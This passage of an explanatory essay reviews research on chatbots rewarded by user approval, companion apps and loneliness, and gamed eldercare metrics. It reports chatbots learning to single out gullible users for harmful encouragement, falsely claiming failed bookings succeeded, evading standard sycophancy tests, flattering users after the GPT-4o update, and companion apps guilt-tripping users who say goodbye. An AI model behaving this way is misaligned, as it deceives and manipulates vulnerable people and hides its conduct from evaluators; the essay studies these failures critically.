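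| Value judgement | Above average | Below average |
| Action | Above average | Below average |

The ratings in the last column are consistent with people rating a chatbot down only for mistakes they notice. Someone who regrets sending a message gives a thumbs-down, but someone who has adopted a false belief thinks the chatbot helped them see the truth and rates it highly. Martin's rating had the same problem, because he had already lost interest in the choir when he gave it.

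These ratings are observational, and few users rate anything. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so it doesn't show how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. Distortion potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot, its users or the people who chose to leave ratings had changed.

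High ratings would do less damage if a preference model corrected for them. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite distortion, such as requests for a moral verdict, and generated 32 replies to each. They then selected the reply the model scored highest from increasingly large groups, which imitates the effect of stronger training. If the model favoured distortion, the share of problematic replies among those selected would rise as the groups grew.

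The preference model hardly raised or lowered the share of these replies, although users seemed to like them. The automated grader was noisy, however, and adding a phrase like "but you know best" sometimes changed its rating of the same advice. The prompts were also artificial, so the test shows little about how often the problem would arise in ordinary use.

### Singling out susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated what could happen if a developer trained a chatbot directly on users' ratings. They started with a small chatbot that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on the ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

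At first, bad behaviour could win over every simulated user. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage users' harmful plans, claim that failed bookings had gone through, and endorse extreme political opinions.

Real users vary much more, so the researchers made the conversations about personal problems more realistic. Only 2% of users now rewarded harmful encouragement, and their descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to recognize these users and encourage them harmfully, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This also happened when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

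A small group can matter in training because the chatbot can please that group without losing approval from other users. If 2% of users go from approving 10% of replies to approving 90%, overall approval still rises by 1.6 percentage points. An evaluation of average behaviour could easily miss the change. In the experiment, the chatbot scored about the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

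Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour, even up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm, though it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but the booking assistant then learned to talk people out of booking instead of lying about failed bookings.

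Most of these results concern users who were easy to please because of what they already wanted or didn't know. In one scenario, though, users were undecided about doing something risky, and those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the chatbot more highly afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Training had rewarded the chatbot for cutting short their deliberation. The researchers acknowledge that this scenario was unrealistic, and they tested no real people in any of the scenarios.

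The chatbot learned all of this with a training horizon of only one or two exchanges. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the behaviour didn't get noticeably worse. They expect better training methods to change that.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that went wrong in a similar way. OpenAI later said the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

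The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.80 and an agreeable one 0.75, while users rate them 0.60 and 0.75. If users' ratings count for 10% of the reward, the candid reply gets 0.78 overall and the agreeable one 0.75. If they count for 30%, the candid reply falls to 0.74 and the agreeable one stays at 0.75. Training then favours agreement, even though the main signal still scores the candid reply higher and the people who designed it still prefer candour.

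OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

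OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, the company could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first explanation, reposted on its community forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

This is the best real-world evidence that rewarding users' approval can make a chatbot more sycophantic. The evidence is limited because the update changed several things at once, and OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. But if the diagnosis is right, users' approval helped make the chatbot sycophantic, and OpenAI then released the update because users approved of it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, probably because the flattery was obvious. A chatbot that flattered only 2% of its users might have stayed in use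 much longer.

### Rules against flattery

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. The rule didn't prevent the April release because nobody had turned it into a test that a new model had to pass. OpenAI researchers were also studying emotional reliance on its chatbot, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if users seemed to like the model. The second promise matters more, because a company that measures flattery can still accept some of it for higher approval.

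The evidence on whether newer models do better is mixed. GPT-5, which OpenAI released a few months after the withdrawal, still endorsed people in the conversations from Cheng and colleagues' experiment about as readily as the version instructed to agree. However, another model had begun those conversations, which may have influenced GPT-5's replies. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next without disappearing, but its summary gives no figures. The 11 models Cheng and colleagues tested now have successors, so their rates shouldn't be taken as those of current chatbots.

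A rule about dependence is harder to check than one about flattery, because no single reply need break it. If Martin asks for help with one message to his friend, a good draft is simply useful. If he asks every day for six months, he may stop working out for himself what he wants to say. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and could miss patterns that develop over time. It suggests studying individual users over longer periods, which would also require closer monitoring of their private conversations. (Later sections cover emotional attachment to chatbots and tests of whether they support people's ability to choose for themselves.)

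### Delegation and comfort

Users often ask for what these studies treat as a risk. Anthropic stresses that people in the flagged conversations took an active part, asking the chatbot what to do, asking whether they were wrong, or having it write something for them. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone else isn't a problem in itself. Children defer to their parents, and a driver with satellite navigation loses little by being unable to navigate by the stars. The high ratings may partly reflect a lasting wish to hand over some decisions.

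Martin can reasonably let a chatbot write to the council about a cancelled bus route. He knows what he wants, and the council doesn't care whether the phrasing is his. An apology to his friend is different, because part of its value is that Martin has thought about what he did. Even then, someone who freezes at a blank page may need help to apologize at all.

A firm verdict can also be right. Sharma and colleagues' classifier flags conversations in which the chatbot calls a user's partner abusive. But some partners are abusive, and a person who has spent years making excuses for one may need to hear it. In the test of the preference model, a direct answer to a moral question counted as a problem, while a refusal or a question about the user's own values could be acceptable. A chatbot trained heavily to meet that standard might become evasive and annoying. Sharma and colleagues also say that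 in an acute crisis, keeping someone safe should come before encouraging independent judgement.

Comfort can also be useful. The human advisers endorsed what people had done in 39% of the requests for advice, and presumably they were often right to. Someone who feels guilty for missing a party because of flu should hear that they did nothing wrong, without being asked to consider the host's perspective.

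These points seem right, but they justify agreement best when people know they are getting it. Someone who asks for encouragement before a job interview knows this, but many of the people in the live chats probably didn't. When they described the chatbot in their own words, 7% of those with the agreeable version called it objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those with the critical version, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The question was open-ended, so others may have thought the same without mentioning it, but nothing suggests that people recognized the agreeable version as one-sided.

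It is also unclear how much the advice helps. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomized trials of sustained conversation with AI, and neither found a discernible long-term benefit to psychological and social health or wellbeing. Asking people to rate the advice after they have acted on it might show which replies helped. A later section discusses this approach.

A chatbot could sometimes ask Martin whether he wants sympathy or an honest opinion about the quarrel. He might find the question irritating, and on a bad evening he would probably choose sympathy. But he would at least know that the chatbot hadn't told him who was right.

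## Companion apps, loneliness and contact with other people

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI mainly offer sympathy, through a chatbot that plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character for weeks or years. Character.AI has 28 million active users (De Freitas, 2026, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*). In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found that a third of 2,028 British adults had turned to AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly to general assistants like ChatGPT.

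### How relief could reduce contact

Loneliness is unpleasant, which can lead people to phone a friend, so a chatbot that relieves it may also make them less likely to call. Suppose Martin is lonely on 100 evenings a year, at 6 on a ten-point scale, and each point gives him a 5% chance of phoning someone. He makes 30 calls a year. If he chats with a companion app first each time and his loneliness drops to 3, he makes 15. Friends who hear from him less may invite him out less. If that leaves him with 120 lonely evenings, he has 120 sessions with the app instead of 100 and makes 18 calls, still fewer than the original 30. He can sincerely rate every session 8 out of 10, and those ratings won't reflect the calls he didn't make.

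But loneliness can also keep people at home. If Martin avoids the phone because he expects a rebuff, a friendly chat with a companion app might cheer him up enough to make the call. He could also rehearse the call with the app. In a survey of American teenagers that De Freitas cites, 18% used companions to practise social interactions.

PsyPost describes an experiment that fits the more pessimistic account. Participants watched a video and imagined an emotionally intelligent chatbot sitting beside them in the room. The more immersive the imagined chatbot, the more they expected to benefit and the less they wanted to see people offline. But they were reacting to a product they had never used, so their answers may not predict well what a lonely person does after a month of using one.

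### Relief from loneliness

The relief that companion apps give from loneliness is fairly well established. De Freitas summarizes experiments, run with colleagues, in which talking to an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to an assistant built for tasks. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard. Over a week of daily use, the relief came back with each session but didn't build up. On this evidence, Martin would feel better after every chat without becoming less lonely over time, and a rating taken at the end of a session would show only that he felt better.

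Studies comparing chatbots with human contact disagree. De Freitas also describes a trial in which daily texting with a companion reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. *CoMPASS* (2026), which introduces a test of whether chatbots encourage one-sided attachment, cites two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. Texting with a stranger is a modest standard for human contact, but someone who does it for a month may make a friend and perhaps meet that friend's friends.

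The most encouraging result for companion apps comes from a six-week study of college students. Those given a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely than students given nothing, and felt more connected to their university. This is the opposite of what you'd expect from the story about Martin's phone calls, but feeling connected to a university isn't the same as seeing more people.

### Liking and wanting

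Psychologists distinguish between liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes that no longer taste good. Kirk and colleagues tested whether liking and wanting also separate when people use chatbots that behave like friends.

The researchers used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a language model's internal calculations to shift its behaviour. Adding the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose weights anyone can download, made it joke, express feelings, claim experiences of its own and show interest in a continuing relationship. Subtracting the vector made the replies formal and impersonal. The researchers used five steering levels, from strongly relationship-avoiding to strongly relationship-seeking.

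They then randomly assigned each of the 2,028 British adults to one strength, and to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British policy debates. Each person had a conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Slightly more than half of the change came from higher ratings for the relationship-avoiding models, and the rest came from lower ratings for the relationship-seeking ones. The two kinds of model seemed about equally helpful throughout.

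Wanting showed a different pattern. Each week, the researchers measured what they call separation distress, or how sad people felt when conversations ended. It was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking models, and it rose over the month with all the models, fastest with the warmer ones. Meanwhile, people felt less and less understood. At the end, those who had used relationship-seeking models were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their inclination at the start. A single conversation had no such effect a month later.

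Real people, not simulated ones, became more inclined to seek AI companionship, and because they were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that the chatbot's warmth caused the change. The shift in preference was modest, and people can want more AI company without wanting less human company.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants into four groups by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. About 45% liked and wanted the chatbot more, but 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependence. They estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also emotional. One in 23 is about 4%, so most of the people who showed the pattern would probably have shown it with a relationship-avoiding model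 too. The 23% may also include people whose scores barely moved, because there was no separate group for small changes.

Sadness is an imperfect measure of wanting. People feel sad on the last day of a good holiday, and separation distress rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The researchers also tested behaviour by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. About 44% did, and the odds were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation. But the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to these two groups, and participants were on average no more likely to say goodbye to relationship-seeking models than to relationship-avoiding ones.

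A developer who trains a chatbot on reactions to single conversations would clearly overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm one later. The warm models still had a 4-point lead after a month, though, so waiting that long wouldn't change the developer's choice. People liked moderately relationship-seeking models most and became most attached to them, but the most extreme version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the most appealing level of relationship-seeking.

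### Effects on wellbeing

Before and after the month, the same participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connectedness. Relationship-seeking made no discernible difference. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations). The estimated effect on social health, which combined loneliness and connectedness, was 0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10). People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm model, but this benefit shrank with repeated conversations.

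The result counts against strong claims of either benefit or harm. On average, a month of warm conversation didn't reduce loneliness the way therapy for it appears to, and it didn't badly damage participants' social lives. However, everyone in this comparison used a chatbot, so it couldn't reveal a loss of human contact that warm and cold models cause equally. Ten minutes a day is also much less than some companion users spend.

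People assigned to emotional conversations ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people assigned to political ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. The political group apparently ended up better off than people who had only a single conversation, while the emotional group was no worse off than them. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the emotional group missed a benefit rather than being directly harmed, though the comparison with the single-conversation group wasn't randomized.

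Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran another four-week trial, with 981 people using OpenAI's GPT-4o. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation, and asked everyone to chat for at least five minutes a day. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than free ones but also slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, which doesn't fit the simple view that intimacy increases dependence.

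Participants who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end of the trial, saw less of other people and were more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. This is the trial's best-known finding, but it is correlational, because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic and let participants decide how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have felt lonelier and talked to the chatbot more because of the breakup.

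At equal amounts of use, both voices were associated with less loneliness and less dependence than text. This comparison has a similar weakness, because the expressive voice led people to use the chatbot for about six minutes a day, compared with about four for text, so people with equal use weren't necessarily alike in other ways. On average, participants in the trial became a little less lonely and also socialized a little less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain either change.

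### When a user says goodbye

Companion apps usually earn money from subscriptions, extras or advertising, so they gain when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what happens when a user tries to leave. Across three sets of real conversations, 11% to 23% contained a farewell, and long conversations were more likely to contain one.

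The researchers had a language model pose as a user of six popular apps. In each conversation, it exchanged four messages with a companion, said goodbye and recorded the reply. Two people then judged whether each of the 1,200 replies, 200 per app, used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. PolyBuzz's companions did so in 59% of replies, Talkie's in 57%, Replika's in 31%, Character.AI's in 26.5% and Chai's in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none.

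About 31% of all 1,200 replies pressured the user to stay. The widely repeated figure of 37% is the average for the five apps other than Flourish. The most common kind of pressure was a complaint that the user was leaving too soon.

An experiment with 1,161 American adults tested whether such replies keep people talking. Participants talked to a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

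| Reply to the goodbye | Average seconds spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| A pretence of physically holding the user back | 63 | 1.6 |
| A demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| A complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| A plea not to be abandoned | 42 | 0.9 |

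All five kinds of pressure kept people longer than the friendly farewell did. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages in the other groups, but enjoyment explained none of the increase. The researchers read 250 conversations that had continued after the pressure, and in 75% of them people repeated that they wanted to leave. Many stayed to be polite, and one offered to come back after eight o'clock.

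This is strong evidence about what happens just after a user says goodbye, but it supports little beyond that. The most effective reply kept people chatting for an extra 82 seconds on average, and they were paid participants who had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes. The researchers recorded what the apps' companions wrote but not why. A company might have written the appeals into its instructions, training on engagement might have produced them, or the model might have copied them from romantic fiction. In a final experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would quit the app, so, like clickbait, they might hurt a company in the long run.

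De Freitas has since suggested how such appeals could reduce human contact. If a companion seems hurt when the user leaves, the user may give it care that would otherwise go to other people. Martin might stay in to comfort the chatbot instead of visiting a friend who has just had an operation. This is still a hypothesis. In the goodbye experiment, guilt didn't explain why people stayed, although 15 minutes may be too short for anyone to feel responsible for a chatbot.

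### Do people see less of each other?

People who use companions heavily often report lower wellbeing, but surveys can't easily show whether companions cause this or whether lonely people simply have more reason to use them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), researchers led by Yutong Zhang and Dora Zhao surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users for a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Those who shared more sensitive personal information with their companions tended to have lower wellbeing. Among people with few friends and relatives to confide in, more intense use was also associated with lower wellbeing, especially if they used the app mainly for companionship.

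The headline overstates these results. Sharing secrets with a chatbot might make people feel worse, but people with painful secrets and nobody else to tell also have more to share with one. Other surveys suggest the opposite association. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion users reported higher wellbeing than others, and the association was strongest among the loneliest.

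Following the same people over time gives slightly better evidence than surveying them once. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the app intensively at the start were more likely to be using it for companionship and telling it personal things a year later, even after the researchers adjusted for how much they had done so before. Those who were still heavily engaged reported lower wellbeing and less time with other people in person.

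Zhang and colleagues' estimates don't fully support their conclusion that less human contact mainly explains the link between engagement and lower wellbeing. A person one standard deviation higher in intensity of use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each standard deviation of time with others went with about 0.14 more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives a loss of roughly 0.02 through reduced contact. The association that didn't pass through contact was larger, at −0.06, though it wasn't statistically significant.

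A bigger problem is that the researchers measured contact with people only in the second survey, so they couldn't check whether it had fallen after companion use rose. A user whose closest friend moved abroad during the year might well have seen fewer people, felt worse and talked to the app more. The Stanford surveys also drew similar people from the same recruitment site and may overlap, so they shouldn't count as two independent findings.

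An experiment on ordinary assistants gives better evidence about contact with other people. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days (306 people) or one day (319 people), and used a browser extension to block the sites. Compared with the one-day group, the 14-day group became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, had more in-person interactions and felt better supported. Two weeks after the experiment ended, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. Their mood and general wellbeing hadn't changed significantly.

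Lonely people's preference for chatbots can't explain this result, because the researchers chose at random who would abstain. But participants' expectations or uneven dropout might. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own social lives, so some may have noticed or remembered more company because they expected to. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the others. The researchers adjusted for this and got similar estimates, but such adjustments can't account for everything that makes people leave a study.

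This also isn't really a test of Martin's companion, because 84% of the participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only about 3% of conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues. A chatbot can apparently reduce contact by answering questions that people used to ask each other, even if it doesn't relieve their loneliness. If ChatGPT tells Martin how to fix a dripping tap, for example, he has less reason to ask his neighbour round.

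Researchers could test the original worry directly by randomly assigning people to spend months with or without a commercial companion app and counting how often they see friends, but none of these researchers did that.

### Attachment, dependence and addiction

Researchers disagree about what to call a strong bond with a chatbot. De Freitas argues that it is a true attachment, with the four signs that psychologists look for between people: users want to stay close to the companion, suffer when they lose it, turn to it for comfort and draw confidence from it in other parts of their lives. Replika users rated their companion as closer than any person except a family member. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet.

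De Freitas considers the evidence weakest for the last sign, the confidence to do other things, which is also the one that matters most for contact with people. A child with a secure bond to a parent goes off to play with other children, and a good companion app might likewise give its user the confidence to join a chess club. Whether companion apps do this is largely unknown.

Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose addiction as a framework for some intensive chatbot use, which is a stronger claim than attachment. They list loss of control, distress on stopping and harm to everyday functioning among the features of such addiction. Their paper describes a 30-year-old software developer who talked to a chatbot for hours each night, slept badly, withdrew from her husband and came to believe that he was secretly writing the chatbot's replies. She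 recovered over several weeks with medication, sleep, psychotherapy and less use of the chatbot. She had also been under severe strain from work and a sick child, and Treuer and Incze accept that they can't establish causation from one case.

The wider literature doesn't settle the matter. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. Most were one-off surveys, and more than half studied students. Researchers used "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" almost interchangeably, and their questionnaires often measured something other than what they had defined. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey that classed 76% of 1,000 users as lightly to moderately dependent, a category so broad that it probably includes many people with no problem. Another review, *Emotional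 Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, concludes that the available evidence doesn't establish emotional dependence on companions as a clinical disorder.

That caution seems right, but a person can lose a lot of company without being ill. If Martin made 15 calls a year instead of 30, that wouldn't meet any definition of addiction. Kirk and colleagues likewise think their results fit severe dependence less closely than displacement, in which a habit of little benefit takes time from better things.

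### Choosing a companion

Some people have good reasons to accept a companion and less human contact. A person who finds company exhausting may prefer a chatbot on most evenings, and someone who works nights may have nobody else awake to talk to. In a survey that De Freitas cites, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. These are users' own accounts, without a comparison group, but a rule that kept lonely people away from companions would have to answer to them. In the Character.AI survey that Stanford HAI describes, intensive users who found their use meaningful or took pride in it also reported high wellbeing. (The next section covers companion robots for older people, where the person using the device may not have chosen it.)

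As with flattery, it matters whether people know what effects to expect. Someone who downloads a companion app is choosing to have a conversation that night. Few people would guess that after a month they may enjoy the chats less and still feel sadder when they end, and they are unlikely to read about it on the sign-up page.

What the conversation replaces also matters. A chat with a companion at three in the morning, when Martin's friends are asleep, probably replaces an hour of lying awake, but the same chat at seven on a choir night may replace going to choir.

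## Calm, safety and dependence in eldercare technology

Many people in nursing homes can't rate their evenings as Martin does. Someone with advanced dementia may not remember the evening or understand a ten-point scale. Staff and regulators therefore rely on what others can count, mainly falls, complaints and episodes of agitation. Low counts are usually good news, but a home can also lower each of them by restricting the resident, who may be unable to tell anyone.

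Suppose Martin is 86, has dementia and lives in such a home. He shouts about six times a night because staff can take forty minutes to answer his call light. If they start answering within five minutes, he may shout only once. A sedative may have the same effect, and the night log will look identical. The sedative can work just by leaving him too drowsy to shout, without changing what he wants or how he judges his nights.

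### Sedation and the agitation count

Even without AI, nursing homes have kept residents calm by sedating them. Doctors use antipsychotic drugs mainly for disorders such as schizophrenia, but the drugs can also sedate people. The US Food and Drug Administration hasn't approved them for dementia, and warns that they may increase the risk of death in older people who have it. Federal rules forbid chemical restraint, which means sedating residents for the convenience of staff when no medical symptom requires it.

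The inspector general of the US health department reviewed inspections of 40 nursing homes and found that some used antipsychotic drugs inappropriately. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes’ Inappropriate Use of Antipsychotic Drugs Poses a Risk to Residents* (2026) describes a woman in Virginia whose home gave her the drugs because she yelled at night. Her family had noticed she got upset when staff were slow to answer her call light. The same home drugged a man who kept trying to get back into bed after staff put him in his wheelchair.

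Staff sometimes knew of a better option than antipsychotics. One woman disliked the spray of the shower and was much calmer when someone poured the water from a cup. The home gave her antipsychotics and left the cup out of her care plan. A director of nursing explained that "medication is fastest and easiest".

The HHS inspector general chose inspections that focused on antipsychotics, so these cases don't show how common the practice is. The office's planned follow-up, *Nationwide Analysis of Antipsychotic Drug Use in Nursing Homes*, should help show that.

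The drugs aren't even very good at producing calm. A 2026 review, *Multimodal Management of Aggression in Dementia Among Geriatric Patients*, concludes that they may slightly reduce some forms of agitation but have a negligible long-term effect on aggression. They probably appeal to busy homes largely because they take less staff time than finding out what is wrong.

Still, some residents need these drugs. The American Psychiatric Association accepts short-term use at the lowest dose when symptoms are severe, dangerous or very distressing, and only after staff have tried other approaches. A man convinced every night that intruders are in his room may have a much better life once the conviction fades.

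### A measure that homes could satisfy on paper

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the largest US public health insurance programmes, tries to discourage misuse of antipsychotics by publishing the percentage of each nursing home's long-stay residents who take them. The percentage counts toward the home's star rating. CMS reports that the national figure fell from 23.9% in late 2011 to 14.2% in mid-2025.

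The measure of antipsychotic use leaves out residents with schizophrenia, who have an accepted reason to take the drugs. Suppose 30 of a home's 100 residents take antipsychotics, and the home then records schizophrenia for 20 of them. The measure now covers only the other 80 residents, 10 of whom take the drugs. The home's rate drops from 30% to 12.5%, although no resident's medication has changed.

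Some homes did this, according to HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (2026). One home's reported rate went from more than 80% to 5% within a few years. In some homes, the electronic records flagged anyone who took an antipsychotic without a schizophrenia diagnosis, which prompted nurses to add one. The false diagnoses also harmed residents. Some with dementia got the wrong treatment, and staff sometimes mistook infections for schizophrenia.

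An earlier HHS OIG study found that reports of schizophrenia with no support in residents' Medicare records rose by 194% between 2015 and 2019. In 99 homes, at least a fifth of residents had such a report in 2019. Prescriptions for anticonvulsants went up while CMS concentrated on antipsychotics. The share of long-stay residents who received some kind of psychotropic drug stayed at about 80% from 2011 to 2019, though the study didn't assess how many of them needed it.

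CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025) announced a stricter measure for January 2026, which checks the diagnoses against insurance claims and picks up prescriptions that the homes hadn't reported. This raises the national figure from 14.64% to 16.98%, so the old measure had been missing roughly one in seven of the residents on antipsychotics. The correction is much smaller than the recorded drop since 2011, which suggests that part of the drop was real, although the stricter method might have raised the 2011 figure too.

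Project PAUSE (2024), a coalition of national organizations that campaigns on long-term care, objects to the measure from the other side. It told Medicare's advisory commission that the measure has unintended consequences for the care of people with cognitive impairment. A home could, for instance, protect its rating by refusing the drugs to the man who sees intruders, because the percentage would count him the same way as the woman who wanted someone to answer her call light.

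### Fewer falls, less walking

Falls are a serious danger to old people, so a fall count measures something that matters. Up to a million patients a year fall in US hospitals, according to *Alarm with care*, a plan for a trial that aims to reduce the use of fall alarms. Medicare doesn't pay hospitals to treat injuries from falls that happen during a stay, and it penalizes hospitals with poor records.

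The easiest way to prevent a fall is to keep the patient in bed. Suppose 100 patients each walk for an hour a day and have one fall for every 500 hours of walking. Over ten days, they walk for 1,000 hours and have two falls. If nurses cut their walking to 15 minutes a day, the total drops to 250 hours. Even if weaker legs double the risk of falling per hour, there is only one fall, so the ward's fall rate halves even though its patients have become worse at walking.

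King, Pecanac and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Fall Prevention on Nurses and Care of Fall Risk Patients*, interviewed 27 hospital nurses and nursing assistants about working under a goal of zero falls. Intense messages from management made nurses afraid of falls, and the nurses restricted the patients most at risk to meet the goal and stop the messages. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Overzealous in preventing falls, hospitals are producing an 'epidemic of immobility'* adds that some nurses wouldn't let patients move on their own after a fall. The interviews show why a conscientious nurse might restrict a patient, though they can't measure how much less patients walked.

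Workload adds to the pressure. In *Nurses using physical restraints*, staff had to cut falls by 10% while managers told them to remove restraints. One nurse estimated that even a minor fall added at least an hour of work for the examination, the report and the call to the family.

Many hospitals turned to alarms that sound when a patient starts to get up. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned 16 nursing units in a city hospital to a programme promoting bed alarms or to usual care, and followed 27,672 patients over 18 months. Units in the programme used alarms on about 64 of every 1,000 patient-days, compared with about 2 in the other units. Falls didn't decrease (risk ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.53). The number of patients physically restrained didn't differ either, so the trial doesn't support the fear that alarms lead to more restraint. Its outcomes didn't include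 how much patients walked.

Haines, Stephen and colleagues pooled 11 randomized trials in *Systematic review and Meta-analysis of Mobilization Alarms to Prevent Falls in Hospitals* and got a similar answer. The fall rate with alarms was 0.93 times the rate without them (0.83 to 1.04), and the rate of falls with injuries was the same. Non-randomized studies had much more favourable results, which may be why hospitals kept buying alarms.

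Another reason may be that alarms comfort the staff. *Mobilisation Alarm Use in Hospitals and Alignment With Person‐Centred Practice* reports that senior nurses recommended them partly to relieve their own and their colleagues' anxiety. But the alarms may distress patients. Nurses in *Nurses’ experiences of using falls alarms in subacute care* said the noise disturbed sleep and made patients more agitated, especially those with cognitive impairment. A ward that uses alarms to reduce falls could therefore fail to reduce them and make its patients more agitated.

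Hospitals can reduce falls in other ways. *Interventions for preventing falls in older people in hospitals* (McLennan, Dyer and Kwok, 2026) reviewed 55 trials with 104,474 participants. Education tailored to patients or staff probably lowers the rate of falls by about 27%, and changes in how a hospital organizes care probably lower it by more than half. Programmes that fitted the local setting, adapted to patients' abilities and involved patients or their families seemed to do better than those that did none of this, though the evidence for this is weaker. The review's main outcomes were falls, fractures, adverse events and costs, so a programme that prevented falls by keeping people in bed could have looked like one that made them steadier on their feet, although it's hard to see how teaching patients about their own risks would keep them in bed.

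### What residents gain from control

If restriction lowers the counts, giving residents more control might improve their lives in ways the counts miss. Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin tested this in a Connecticut nursing home for their paper *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). The home's administrator told residents on one floor that they were responsible for themselves, and they got choices to make and a plant to look after. He told residents on another floor that the staff were responsible for them, and the staff watered their plants. Afterwards, the first group was more alert, took a more active part in life at the home and had a greater sense of wellbeing.

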